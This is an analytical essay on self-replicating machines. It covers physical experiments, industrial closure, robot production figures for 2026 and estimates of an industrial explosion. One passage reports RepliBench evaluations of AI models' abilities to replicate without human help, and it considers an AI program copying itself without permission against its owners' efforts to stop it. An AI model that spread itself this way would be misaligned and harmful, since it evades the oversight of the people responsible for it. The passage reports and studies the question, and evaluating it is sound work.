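*Fifty Years of Self-Assembly Experimentation* (Groß and Dorigo, 2007) reviews 22 systems whose parts physically join. The carpenter who cut Penrose's blocks decided everything about a pair except the order of its two blocks. The review classes these pairs as one-bit replication because the starting pair determines only that order.

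Homer Jacobson, a chemist at Brooklyn College, added sensing and active control in 1958, using a model railway. Two kinds of car circulated on an oval track. One carried the instructions for reproduction on a device like a punch card, and the other could detect passing cars and switch the points. Jacobson parked one of each on a siding as the parent. Together they steered one passing car of each kind onto the next siding, where the two formed a second pair. The parent did not have to copy the instructions, because every car of the first kind already carried them. Jacobson acknowledged that his models were "simple assemblies of complex parts", whereas living things are complex assemblies of simple parts.

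A later robot made of Lego worked in much the same way, although it drove itself. *Swarm Robotic Behaviors and Current Applications* (Schranz, Umlauft and colleagues, 2020) describes how it followed lines on the floor to find four subsystems that people had already put together. It joined them using magnets and shaped blocks. The replica worked as soon as it was complete because its controller already contained the program.

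*Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and colleagues, 2005), a short paper in *Nature*, describes the best-known experiment, which used modular robots built from cubes. According to Cornell University's announcement, *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005), each cube was about four inches wide and contained a motor, electromagnets and the complete program for replication. A diagonal cut divided each cube into two halves that could swivel, so a stack of cubes could bend and pick things up.

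The robot was made of four cubes. To reproduce, it bent over and set its top cube on the table, then took new cubes from two feeding stations and stacked them on the first. A robot cannot reach over another of the same height, so the unfinished copy helped by bending and then standing itself up. The process took about two and a half minutes, according to the paper's figure caption as quoted in *Robotics* (2005), a blog post. People only had to put new cubes on the feeding stations. The table supplied electricity through contacts in its surface.

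If every robot kept copying itself every two and a half minutes, one robot would become 1,024 in 25 minutes. Each copy uses four new cubes, so somebody would have to make 4,092 cubes and deliver them to the right places. The growth of the population would depend much more on how fast people supplied cubes than on how fast the robots stacked them.

Hod Lipson, who led the Cornell laboratory, regards self-replication as a matter of degree that depends on the surroundings. A rabbit, for example, replicates well in a forest, badly in a desert and not at all in deep space.

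### Copying from a jumble

The Cornell cubes were always placed exactly where they were needed. In the same year, Saul Griffith and colleagues at MIT published an experiment in which the parts arrived at random. They put small robotic blocks on an air table, which works like an air-hockey table, and shook them about. Each block had sensors, a latch, its own battery and a program that controlled which neighbours it could join. Blocks that met correctly latched together, and a second step separated any that had joined wrongly, according to *Self-replicating (macro-)bots*, a blog post about the experiment.

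Levine writes that a correct structure could first appear by chance and then multiply. But according to the abstract of Griffith's doctoral thesis, *Growing machines*, the blocks do not assemble until someone introduces a string for them to copy. Groß and Dorigo also list the system as one that needs a seed. The system therefore demonstrates copying, but not how the first replicator would arise.

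The MIT blocks copied a string of five units, each of which stood for a 0 or a 1. There are 32 possible strings, so the parent passed on some information. Groß and Dorigo count zero bits for the Cornell cubes, because every cube already contained the design and the parent had no information of its own to pass on. The MIT strings could do nothing except be copied, but because they passed on information, they were closer to von Neumann's tape than the Cornell robots were.

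Error correction becomes more important as the copy gets larger. If each part has a 99% chance of being placed correctly, a string of five comes out perfect about 95% of the time, but a machine of 1,000 parts comes out perfect only about once in 23,000 attempts. Getting nine out of ten of these larger machines right would require an error rate of about one in 10,000 parts, or a way to find and fix mistakes during assembly. Factories rely heavily on inspection for the same reason.

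Griffith also showed that a string of square tiles could fold into any flat shape made of square pixels, and he folded the letters M, I and T from four types of magnetic tile. He suggested that a system with four types of tile, each with seven possible states, could reproduce any solid shape by copying a string and then folding it. A cell makes a protein in a similar way, by building a chain that folds up. Such a system would reproduce only a robot's shape, and a working robot also needs motors, wiring and a source of power.

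These experiments mostly showed that a method could work. Groß and Dorigo list five systems that had copied a template, including those of Penrose, Cornell and MIT, but record no systematic measurements of replication over repeated trials for any of them. Few of the physical systems they reviewed had 50 or more modules. The modules needed sophisticated design and usually took a lot of human work to make.

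### Making the parts

The Cornell robots could assemble parts but not make them. RepRap, a project that the engineer Adrian Bowyer started at the University of Bath in 2005, developed a cheap 3D printer that builds objects from melted plastic, including many of its own parts, but cannot assemble those parts itself. In May 2008, the first complete "child" printer made a part for a "grandchild" within minutes of being assembled.

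People had to assemble each copy of an early RepRap 3D printer. They also had to buy the motors, electronics and metal rods, because the printer could make only about half of the parts, not counting nuts and bolts. Even this figure overstates what the printer could do, since it counts a plastic bracket the same as a circuit board. The parts a RepRap cannot print need the most elaborate factories.

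Later work has extended what printers can make. Taylor and Dorin wrote in 2020 that the technology could not yet generally print a complete robot, with its electronics, motors and power source, without help, but that it was moving quickly in that direction. Some researchers simplify the parts. Will Langford and colleagues, for instance, proposed a set of thirteen basic types, covering structure, flexible joints, electronics and movement. A machine that could make and assemble all thirteen would not need a separate process for every component.

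### Robots that select, gather and grow

In *Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development*, Luzius Brodbeck, Simon Hauser and Fumiya Iida (2015) let a machine design its offspring. Their "mother robot" was an industrial arm that built small crawling robots by gluing together one to five ready-made cubes, some of them motorized. It tested how far each robot moved, kept the best designs and altered them to produce the next generation. Over ten generations of ten robots each, the fastest crawlers became more than twice as fast.

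The researchers supplied the arm, the cubes and the glue, but they did not choose the winning designs. The experiment selected among physical machines with very little human help once it was running. It was not self-reproduction, because the arm built crawlers, which built nothing themselves. Calling the arm a mother hides this difference, since a mother in Butler's sense would have to make another industrial arm.

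*Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (Kriegman et al., 2021) describes tiny swimming clusters of frog embryo cells whose offspring could also reproduce. The clusters swam in a dish with thousands of loose cells and pushed some of them into piles. The larger piles grew cilia, the hair-like structures that cells use for swimming, and after about five days they could gather piles themselves. The process usually stopped after a generation or two. A computer search for better shapes found one resembling the video-game character Pac-Man, and clusters with that shape kept the process going for up to four generations.

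People had to move each generation to a new dish with fresh cells. The cells, which could already stick together, produce energy and grow cilia, did nearly all the difficult work. These complex parts came ready-made from frogs, just as the complex parts at Cornell had come from engineers. The experiment shows that reproduction by gathering parts can work over several generations, but it provides very little evidence about whether machines made of motors and chips could do the same.

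In *Robot metabolism* (*Science Advances*, 2025), Philippe Wyder and colleagues studied how robots can grow by adding modules. Each module was a bar that could lengthen and shorten, with magnets at each end. Single bars crawled around and joined into flat shapes, some of which then folded into three-sided pyramids. A pyramid that picked up an extra bar and used it as a walking stick moved about two-thirds faster downhill. The robots could also replace damaged parts.

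Von Neumann's design did not cover repair. A machine that can repair and enlarge itself with parts from other machines needs fewer deliveries, but taking those parts does not increase the total number of parts. If people stopped making bars, the robots could only rearrange existing ones, and the number of robots would fall as bars wore out.

### Where the complexity was

In all these experiments, most of the complexity was in what people or nature supplied:

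| System | Supplied ready-made | Done by the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Penrose's blocks | Shaped blocks, a channel, shaking, a starting pair | Made other blocks link in the same order |
| Jacobson's trains | Cars with instructions and sensors, track, power | Picked out two cars and parked them together |
| Cornell cubes | Cubes with motors and programs, in fixed places, and power | Stacked four of them |
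| MIT blocks | Blocks with latches, batteries and programs, and a string to copy | Copied the order of five units and removed errors |
| RepRap | Motors, electronics, metal parts, plastic, assembly | Printed about half of its parts |
| Mother robot | The arm, cubes and glue | Built, tested and redesigned small crawlers |
| Frog-cell clusters | Living cells, fresh dishes | Swept cells into piles |
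| Magnetic bars | Complete bars with motors | Added bars to its own body |

The middle column lists what the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse in 1967 called the *Rahmen*, or frame. The frame is everything a self-reproducing system needs from outside, from raw materials to tools and information. The simpler the frame, the more independent the machine. A Cornell robot depends on a frame that includes motor and computer chip factories far more complicated than the robot itself. Zuse tried to build a machine with a simpler frame, using a small range of standard parts, but abandoned it unfinished in 1974.

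According to Schranz and colleagues, the Cornell researchers similarly concluded that the more modules a machine has, and the simpler and more alike they are, the more of the information in the copy comes from the machine rather than from its parts. This suggests that the share of information that comes from the machine is a better measure of progress than the number of generations. By that measure, correctly stacking 4,000 simple pieces would be more impressive than stacking four complex ones, even if it took a month.

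People can stop making the motorised cubes that these machines need, whereas grass grows whether or not anyone wants rabbits. This difference answers the objection that the standard is unfair because no organism makes everything it uses (people, for example, cannot make their own vitamin C). It also answers Butler, who made the same point about flowers and bees. Machines would stop depending on people in this way only if they also took over the production of the parts, which depends on the closure of a whole industrial system.

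### Why software copies so easily

Programs have reproduced themselves for decades. Nils Barricelli, a mathematical biologist, ran the first such experiments in 1953 on a computer at Princeton that von Neumann's group had built. He placed small whole numbers in a row of 512 memory squares. At each step, a number copied itself to another square, at a distance determined by its value. When Barricelli changed the rules so that numbers could copy themselves only with the help of others nearby, groups formed and reproduced together.

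Copying was a basic operation in Barricelli's world, so he did not have to work out how one number could build another. Similarly, any program on a modern computer can use the operating system to duplicate a file. Robert Morris's Internet worm of 1988 caused widespread damage by spreading from one machine to another without a builder or a supply of parts. Software has a very elaborate frame, in Zuse's sense, but people have already built it and keep it running for their own reasons.

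AI models are software too. A connection carrying ten gigabits a second could transfer a one-terabyte model file in about 13 minutes. But the copy also needs a suitable computer and someone or something to pay for it.

In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, published *RepliBench*, a set of tests of the separate abilities an AI system would need to spread without human help. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 kinds of task, and on nine of the 20 in their hardest versions. Models did poorly at passing identity checks and at keeping copies running reliably. The institute concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat but were improving quickly. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 reported that success rates on its self-replication tests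 had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025.

Models have become considerably more capable since then, so the 2025 scores are a poor guide to what the newest ones can do. But the institute ran its tests in controlled settings, and passing each test separately is easier than completing the whole sequence while the computers' owners try to stop it.

A program that spread in this way could be hard to remove, and it would meet part of the second premise, since it would make working copies of itself without permission. But it would not make computers, so its numbers could grow very quickly only until it had used all the computers it could reach. After that, they could grow only as fast as factories made new computers.

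## Can robots run the whole supply chain without people?

Robots need factories for nearly everything in their bodies, as software does for its computers. The G1, a small humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, starts at $13,500, according to *Unitree G1 — самый продаваемый человекоподобный роботом в мире* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. It weighs about 35 kilograms and has 23 to 43 motorised joints, a laser scanner, a depth camera and a battery that lasts about two hours. To make another G1, someone has to refine copper for the windings, make magnets for the motors and cells for the battery, machine the frame, produce the chips, and generate the electricity for all this.

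No robot could carry the equipment for even one of these jobs. The unit that reproduces would have to be a whole network of mines, refineries, power stations, chip plants and factories that makes robots among other products and uses them as part of its workforce. Butler suggested something similar when he compared a complicated machine to a city. The network would also have to replace its furnaces, turbines and lorries as they wore out, or it would slowly run down no matter how many robots it made.

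### What the network would have to make

Closure is the degree to which a production system makes everything it needs to reproduce. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, turned this idea into an engineering test. They edited the report of a ten-week summer study, held for NASA in 1980, which included a design for a factory that would copy itself on the Moon. The test is whether the factory's output covers everything the factory consists of and uses. It has to pass in four respects:

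- *Parts*: it can make and assemble every component.
- *Materials*: it can extract every substance those components contain from its surroundings.
- *Energy*: it can generate enough power, in the right form, for every process.
- *Information*: it can direct every process itself, including planning and fault-finding.

*Are self replicating machines feasible* points out that a self-replicating factory must make not only its components but also all the tools that make them. It must also make enough of everything, quickly enough. A factory that can make ball bearings still fails if it makes 900 when its copy needs 1,000, or if the bearings take three years and everything else takes one.

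Closing one gap tends to open others. A factory that lacks bearings can add a grinding machine, but it may not be able to make the machine's spindle, motor or coolant pump. Suppose a design starts with a list of *N* kinds of part, and each kind requires on average *r* further kinds not yet on the list. If *r* is below 1, the full list has *N*/(1 − *r*) entries. For an *N* of 1,000, that is 2,000 entries when *r* is 0.5 and 10,000 when *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the list never ends.

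In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a book-length survey of designs and experiments, Freitas and Merkle (2004) compare closing these gaps to writing a sentence that correctly states how many times it uses each letter. Correcting one count changes the letters in the sentence, which can make another count wrong.

The list must end somewhere, because the world's industry already makes all its own machines. Freitas and Merkle quote the engineer George Friedman, who argued that the factories of the United States, taken together, can evidently produce more factories, "or where else did they come from?" They also describe Henry Ford's River Rouge plant outside Detroit, which took in iron ore, coal, timber and rubber, mostly from Ford's own mines, forests and plantations, and made its own steel, glass, tyres and engines. The plant came close to complete closure for cars, but it did not produce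 another plant like itself, and the cars it made could not build one either.

Both examples also depended on many workers. Freitas and Merkle reply that an economy that produces all of its own structure is self-replicating whether people or computers control it. Like Butler's view that machines already reproduce with human help, this definition leaves open whether machines could do it without people. As evidence that they could, Freitas and Merkle cite computer viruses, which copy themselves without anyone controlling them. But copying a file is simpler than running a mine, which involves dealing with floods, broken drills and ore that is worse than expected.

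### One missing part

Suppose robots can do everything needed to make more robots except produce the chips. Each new robot needs one set of chips, and people supply a million sets a year. The robots then can't make more than a million new robots a year, however capable they are.

Suppose also that the population starts at 1,000 and that each robot can build one other robot a year:

| Year | Robots if they make their own chips | Robots with a million imported chip sets a year |
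|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 10 | 1.02 million | 1.02 million |
| 15 | 33 million | 6 million |
| 20 | 1.05 billion | 11 million |

For the first ten years, relying on imported chips doesn't slow growth, because there are more chip sets than the robots can use. After that, the chip supply limits growth, which becomes linear. By year 20, the robots could build ten times as many new robots as the chips allow, so they can't use most of their capacity for reproduction. If each robot wears out after eight years and its chips can't be reused, the population stops growing at eight million.

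The chips in a 35-kilogram robot might weigh 100 grams. Robots that made everything except the chips would make 99.7% of themselves by weight, but they would still depend completely on the people who supply the chips. So a high percentage of closure is weak evidence of independence unless we know what is missing and who could withhold it.

Imports would not stay fixed, because a chip company facing such strong demand would build more plants, and robots might do the building. Better designs could also use fewer chips. If each year's robots needed 10% fewer chips than the last, the same imports would support about 11% more robots every year. The ceiling therefore depends on decisions as well as on technology. If the suppliers keep expanding, growth can continue at a rate they choose.

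### A factory for the Moon

The 1980 study tried to design a system with nothing missing. Its "seed" would weigh 100 tons, use 1.7 megawatts and make 100 tons of its own components a year, enough for one copy. After landing, five robots would spend a year melting the lunar soil into basalt slabs and paving a circular platform 120 metres across. More robots would dig soil from a pit around the edge. Chemical plants would separate this soil with acid, and a casting robot and lasers would turn the products into parts. Other robots would assemble the parts under a roof of solar cells, which made up 22 of the 100 tons.

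The study's best-known numbers were mostly starting assumptions. The team chose a mass of 100 tons partly because four Apollo missions could have delivered about that much, and chose a year as a suitable replication time. It then estimated that the factory's equipment would weigh 63 to 146 tons and need 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts of power. The assumed mass falls inside this range, so the design is at least consistent. But Freitas and Gilbreath call the figures "only crude estimates", and nobody has built the factory to check them.

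Freitas and Merkle stress that the NASA team wanted its self-replicating factory to supply all its own parts, materials and energy. It would not necessarily have supplied all its own information, since operators on Earth could have run it by remote control. Earlier studies had found that factories in space could make 90–96% of what they needed and import the other 4–10% from Earth as "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Those factories were not meant to replicate, and their import share is easily mistaken for that of the NASA design.

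The team did most of its calculations on materials. It asked how much lunar soil the factory would have to process for each kilogram of machinery. For any one element, the answer is:

*R* = *O*/(*E* × *I*)

Here *O* is the element's share of the finished machine, *I* is its share of the soil, and *E* is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, which the team put at 93%. Lunar soil is 6.8% aluminium, so a machine that is 10% aluminium needs about 1.6 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine to supply it. Copper makes up 14.4 parts per million of the soil, so a machine that is only 1% copper needs about 750 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine.

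The scarcest element therefore determines how much soil the factory has to dig. A machine with the same mixture of 84 elements as American industry would need nearly 3,000 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine. The team cut this to 45 kilograms by using only 18 elements, for example by replacing copper wire with aluminium. Every mixture it examined reached 90% closure with 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine. The last 10% required ten to a thousand times as much digging, so the team thought it might be cheaper to import 5–10% of the materials.

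Friedman calculated that a factory that makes 96% of itself needs only one twenty-fifth of the deliveries that a factory shipped whole would need. But every copy still needs the other 4%, so a thousand copies of a 100-ton factory would require 4,000 tons from Earth. People could halt the programme by cancelling a launch.

Chips top everyone's list of vitamin parts because making a few ounces of them takes tons of equipment. The NASA team still included a chip plant in its design, and estimated that it would weigh 7 tons and use 20 kilowatts. That estimate is now the most outdated part of the design, because the most advanced chips had tens of thousands of transistors in 1980 and have tens of billions today. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the newest chips, and a single one weighs more than the whole lunar seed.

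Robots could use simpler chips, which are good enough to control a motor or a furnace, but large AI models need advanced ones. A network that simplified its chips to achieve closure in parts would have less computing power to run itself, which would make closure in information harder to achieve. Factories on Earth have the same problem.

Freitas and Merkle hoped to avoid heavy machinery by building with individual atoms. They describe a proposed arm with about four million atoms and only 50 parts. In theory it could assemble its own mass in about four seconds, but nobody has built one. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* also claims that the technology to create self-replicating hardware already existed in 2004. This was true in the laboratory, as long as someone supplied the complicated parts ready-made. The book does not establish how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be,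 which the NASA study had also been unable to determine.

### Robots in 2026

Most robots today are arms bolted to factory floors. The International Federation of Robotics reported in September 2026, in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, that industry was using about 5 million robots at the end of 2025, 9% more than a year earlier and more than twice as many as seven years before. The Romanian outlet DCNews, in *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja*, puts the total at 5.08 million, with 603,000 installed during the year. China installed 59% of the new ones. The federation expects installations to rise to 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, which would be steady rather than explosive growth.

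Humanoids matter to this question despite their small numbers, because they might do the jobs that still need a person to walk over and use their hands. The federation counted about 7,000 sold in 2025, including only full-size models over 140 centimetres tall for commercial and professional work (*Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, 2026, on LiveNews.co.nz). A count like this leaves out Unitree's G1, which is about 127 centimetres tall. Unitree says it has made 10,000 to 20,000 G1s since May 2024.

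Differing definitions probably also explain some of the disagreement over the 2026 figures. For the first half of the year, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists counts of 19,100, more than 22,000 and more than 30,000, the last for Chinese companies alone. The research company IDC counted almost 25,000, according to *IDC* (2026), an article from the car-industry news service Gasgoo. Liao (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, reports that the head of a Chinese industry body claimed over 40,000. All of these sources agree that output has grown several times over in a year and that China makes most of it.

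Counterpoint Research put shipments of humanoid robots at 22,000 for the first half of the year. It later put the nine-month total at over 38,000, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Bank of America had forecast 90,000 for the full year. By Counterpoint's figures, manufacturers would have to ship about 52,000 in the last quarter to meet that forecast, more than three times as many as in the third.

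Most of these robots don't make anything. Counterpoint attributes the growth mainly to shops, amusement parks and public transport, and describes use in factories and warehouses as mostly experimental. The Straits Times reported in *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* that, according to the federation's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, many of the humanoids sold in 2025 did no productive work either, because research institutes and companies had bought them to generate data for training AI. Carmakers, among the keenest early users, were testing a handful or at most a few dozen in their plants.

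Tesla has much larger plans. In October 2026 it told shareholders that it had begun building its Optimus humanoid to production standards in a former car factory in California, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Tesla lance la production du robot Optimus* (2026). Elon Musk is aiming for 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, or about a million a year, though he warned that production would increase slowly, with setbacks. Tesla will keep this year's robots in-house for tests and data collection, according to La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica*.

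### Robots that help to build robots

On 12 September 2026 the Chinese company UBTECH opened a plant in Liuzhou where its humanoids help to make other humanoids. MixNews' *Роботы делают роботов* (2026) distinguishes the company's plans from what the plant has done so far. UBTECH designed the line to finish a robot every ten minutes and more than 10,000 a year, which is consistent with running it for about 1,700 hours a year, or roughly one shift a day. These figures describe capacity, and the new plant has not yet shown that it can sustain that pace.

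People still work at Liuzhou alongside the robots. UBTECH hasn't disclosed what share of the work its robots do on their own, so outsiders can't tell whether they build robots or mainly carry boxes for the people who do. The company says its Walker S2 can lift 15 kilograms, reach from the floor to 1.8 metres and change its own battery in about three minutes. Changing its own battery saves people one regular job, but they still have to maintain and repair the robot.

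Gershenson and Čejková consider factories where robots build robots to be science fiction. This is still true of factories where robots do all the work, but it was already wrong in 2021 for factories where they do only part of it, since the Japanese company Fanuc had been using robots to assemble robots for years.

The best evidence of useful work comes from plants that make or move things other than robots. BMW reported in June 2026 that Figure AI's Figure 02 humanoid helped build more than 30,000 cars in South Carolina over ten months of 2025. It picked up metal parts and positioned them for welding. This is stronger evidence than a manufacturer's video, because a customer reported it and the work lasted for months. Afifi-Sabet (2026) writes in *Quote of the day by Figure AI founder and CEO Brett Adcock* that the newer Figure 03 sorted over 100,000 packages on a public live stream.

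The quotation in that title is "We're building a new species here". Adcock's company has shown that a robot can do a narrow job many thousands of times, but not that a robot could repair the welding line or make any of the motors in its own arm.

### Hands and data

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued in his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that humanoid robots would not become dexterous by training largely on videos of people at work, as companies such as Tesla and Figure were doing. Video shows how a hand moves but not what it feels. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and people use them constantly, for instance to notice that a screw has started to cross its thread. Brooks argued that engineers know how to record sound and images for machine learning but have no comparable tradition of recording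 touch.

The results from 2026 don't refute him. Positioning sheet metal and sorting packages are real jobs, but people have chosen and arranged them so that a robot can do them mostly by sight. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) reports that robots in car factories are still slower than people. Musk has acknowledged that Optimus struggles to complete varied tasks independently, according to TechRadar's *Unitree says its 'self-evolving robots' are the next big leap for humanoids*.

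The manufacturers seem to have accepted part of Brooks's diagnosis. AgiLink, an offshoot of the Chinese company AgiBot, has launched a robot hand with touch sensors over its whole surface, which it calls the first in the industry, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share*. AgiLink has made over 15,000 hands of various kinds. If hands like this produce useful records of touch, they could supply what Brooks said was missing. But AgiLink's claim is about the hardware, and sensors alone don't give a robot skill. Better evidence of skill would be a robot that could plug in a wiring harness or replace a worn bearing on a machine it had never seen.

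Brooks's objection also matters less for some parts of the network than others. The five million industrial robots do a great deal of work without human-like hands because engineers have arranged the work around them. Touch matters most where engineers can't arrange the work in advance, as in repairs, wiring and construction.

Robots also have far less training data than large language models. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in *Science Robotics* in August 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. Data for robots is harder to collect. Videos don't record forces, simulations are much better at teaching robots to walk than to handle objects, and a person operating a robot by remote control produces only one hour of data for each hour of work. Goldberg recommended using ordinary engineering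 to make robots useful enough to sell, so that they could collect data while they worked.

A rough calculation shows how much the time needed to close the gap depends on the number of robots. If Goldberg's years are round-the-clock, they come to about 880 million hours. If each robot recorded 2,000 hours a year, the 38,000 humanoids that Counterpoint counted would need eleven or twelve years to record that much, and a million would need about five months. So the gap could close quite quickly if Tesla reached its target.

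The calculation is optimistic because it counts an hour of work as equal to an hour of reading, but a robot that loads the same metal parts for ten months collects many records of nearly the same movement. The calculation also assumes that companies can find paying work for a million robots before the robots are skilled enough to do it. Companies are acting as if Goldberg was right about the data shortage, since they buy humanoids for the data and Tesla is keeping its first production models in-house. Unitree wants to reduce the need for human engineers by having AI write and test its robots' software, but people will still assess the results.

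### The last jobs people would do

Final assembly is unlikely to be the last step that needs people, because it is repetitive, it happens in one place, and a company can redesign the product to suit the robots. Three other kinds of work look much harder to automate.

Making chip-manufacturing equipment is probably the hardest job to automate. Companies make few of these machines, so robots would have little chance to learn by repetition. The parts come from thousands of specialised suppliers, and losing a single one could stop production. Unplanned repair is difficult for the reasons Brooks gives, and because each breakdown may be new. Building new mines and plants requires both heavy and delicate work on a site that changes every day. AI may well take over planning and supervision before any of these jobs, because software has improved much faster than robot hands.

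Human labour limits the network's growth in the same way as the imported chips do. If each robot takes 200 hours of human work, counting everyone from the miner to the repair crew, a million people working 2,000 hours a year could support ten million new robots annually. If each robot takes two hours, they could support a billion. Automation can remove almost all of this limit while people are still essential to production. The people who do the last two hours of work could stop production by going on strike.

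Useful early figures would be the hours of human work per robot along the whole supply chain, the share of robots' working time in which a person controls them remotely, and a list of every kind of part that comes from outside the network. Parts should be counted by kind rather than by weight, because the most important ones make up very little of the total weight. UBTECH could start by publishing the share of the work at Liuzhou that its robots do. A fall in human hours would show that people were becoming less of a limit, but the network would have to run with no people at all to show that it no longer needed them.

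To show that robots can run the whole supply chain without people, someone would have to close off an industrial region to people, spare parts and remote operators, and let it run on its own raw materials and power. The test would have to outlast the region's stocks of spares, because a well-stocked factory can look independent for months. During the test, the robots would have to build a second set of plants, including a chip plant and the equipment inside it. They would then have to use the second set to build a third, since the second might contain parts from the original that the robots could not replace.

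## How fast could a robot population grow?

If robots could already do every job in the supply chain, including repairs and building chip-making equipment, which look hardest to automate, how fast their numbers grew would depend on how long the whole network of mines, power stations and factories took to double. Going from one million robots to about eight billion, or one for every person, takes 13 doublings. The world's stock of robots last doubled in about six years. At that pace, 13 doublings would take about 78 years, compared with 13 years if the stock doubled every year.

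Several researchers think one year is about right. They expect an industrial explosion, in which automated factories build more and better automated factories and physical growth accelerates. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar set out the idea in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They describe the paper as a rough research note, published to get feedback, and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

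### From phone cameras to nanomachines

Davidson and Hadshar divide the explosion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. People might wear phones whose cameras and microphones let an AI system watch their work and advise them in real time, while other systems reorganise whole factories. They guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply a factor of two for better workers, three for better-run firms and two for office workers moving into manual jobs, then round the resulting 12 down to ten.

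Tenfold is probably too high. Good firms are productive partly because they employ good workers, so the first two factors overlap. Doubling the number of workers in the same factories also would not double output, unless the extra workers could run machines that now stand idle at night.

In the second stage, robots replace the human workers, and the network of factories can reproduce without people. The third stage moves to nanotechnology, because small objects are quicker to make than large ones.

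Davidson and Hadshar expect all this to start later and go more slowly than the intelligence explosion. A company can run millions of copies of an AI system as soon as training ends, but it would need years to build millions of units of a new robot.

### Two routes to one year

Their estimates of the doubling time concern the start of the second stage, with today's machinery and plenty of cheap AI to control it.

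One way to estimate the growth rate is to calculate how long factories take to produce goods worth as much as themselves. In 2022, American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If they had produced only new buildings and equipment, they would have doubled their stock in about two years (5.4/2.6). (The note gives these figures in billions, but $2.6 billion would be only about $8 per American.) Davidson and Hadshar shorten this to about a year because they think AI could make the same machinery two to four times as productive.

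The two-year estimate leaves out what new machines would produce before the two years were up. If they went to work immediately, the stock would grow by 48% a year, compounded continuously, and double in about 17 months. But the estimate also leaves out the mines, power stations and railways that serve the manufacturers, which would have to double too.

The other estimate starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and can do any manual job. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar suppose that the robot does six times as much work, because it works day and night and AI directs it as well as the best workers direct themselves. It would do $240,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in five months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a similar calculation, using a worker who earns $50,000 a year and a robot that works five times as many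 hours, and also gets a result of less than six months.

The five-month estimate leaves out most of the cost of new factories. A robot's price today includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, because the owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years of output. If the robots doubled every year, one year's output would have to cover it, and the factory cost per robot would be ten times as high. With a doubling every two years it would be five times as high, but the robots would also have nearly five times as long to earn the money. (The note gives six times, a small slip.) So Davidson and Hadshar lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. They then shorten it to about one year, assuming that half of a robot's present cost is for human thinking, such as design and management, which AI would do for almost nothing.

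They rightly give this method less weight. A robot earns $240,000 a year only while robots are scarce, because competition among them would push down the price of manual work. The calculation explains why investors would rush to buy the first million robots, but it is little help in estimating how fast anyone could build the next billion. The note is also inconsistent about the result, since its main text puts the first doublings at about a year but its appendix ends with "a few years".

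### What every industry buys from every other

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, made a more detailed calculation in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). It starts from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The entries for aluminium, for example, include the electricity and ore that smelters buy. Other tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry holds. The economist Wassily Leontief developed this method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points.

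John von Neumann, who designed the universal constructor, also worked out how fast an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. For an economy with a single product, the growth rate is:

*g* = (1 − *a* − *d*)/*k*

Producing each dollar of yearly output uses up inputs worth *a*, wears out equipment that costs *d* to replace, and requires equipment worth *k* in total. If *a* is 40 cents, *d* is 6 cents and *k* is 90 cents, the economy grows by 60% a year, compounded continuously, and doubles in about 14 months. Binder makes the same calculation for all the industries together and finds the mix that can grow fastest.

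His technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), adds one complication at a time. Converted from growth rates, the doubling times in years are:

| Complications, added in turn | Plants run their present hours | Plants run round the clock |
|---|---|---|
| None: robot labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computers cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and fuel need twice the equipment | 1.4 | 1.0 |
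| Building takes time | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Binder's results are similar for other rich countries. With free labour, the German economy would double in 1.8 years and the French in 1.0.

Binder prices a robot at $30,000, much less than Davidson and Hadshar, so his robot pays for itself in six weeks. The economy still takes about a year to double because robots are a small part of what it has to build. In his fastest-growing economy, robot manufacturing makes up 1.4% of output, while construction and machinery make up more than a third. Binder writes that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computers would not significantly affect growth. This conflicts with his own figures, in which the increase lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1 at current working hours.

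Three researchers reached about one year, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because their estimates are not fully independent. Binder helped suggest the factory method to Davidson and Hadshar, Davidson commented on drafts of Binder's series, and all three rely on figures from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. Binder's assumptions are stricter, however. He includes mines, power stations and roads, and he keeps production methods as they were in 2017, whereas Davidson and Hadshar's factory method reaches one year only if AI makes the machinery more productive.

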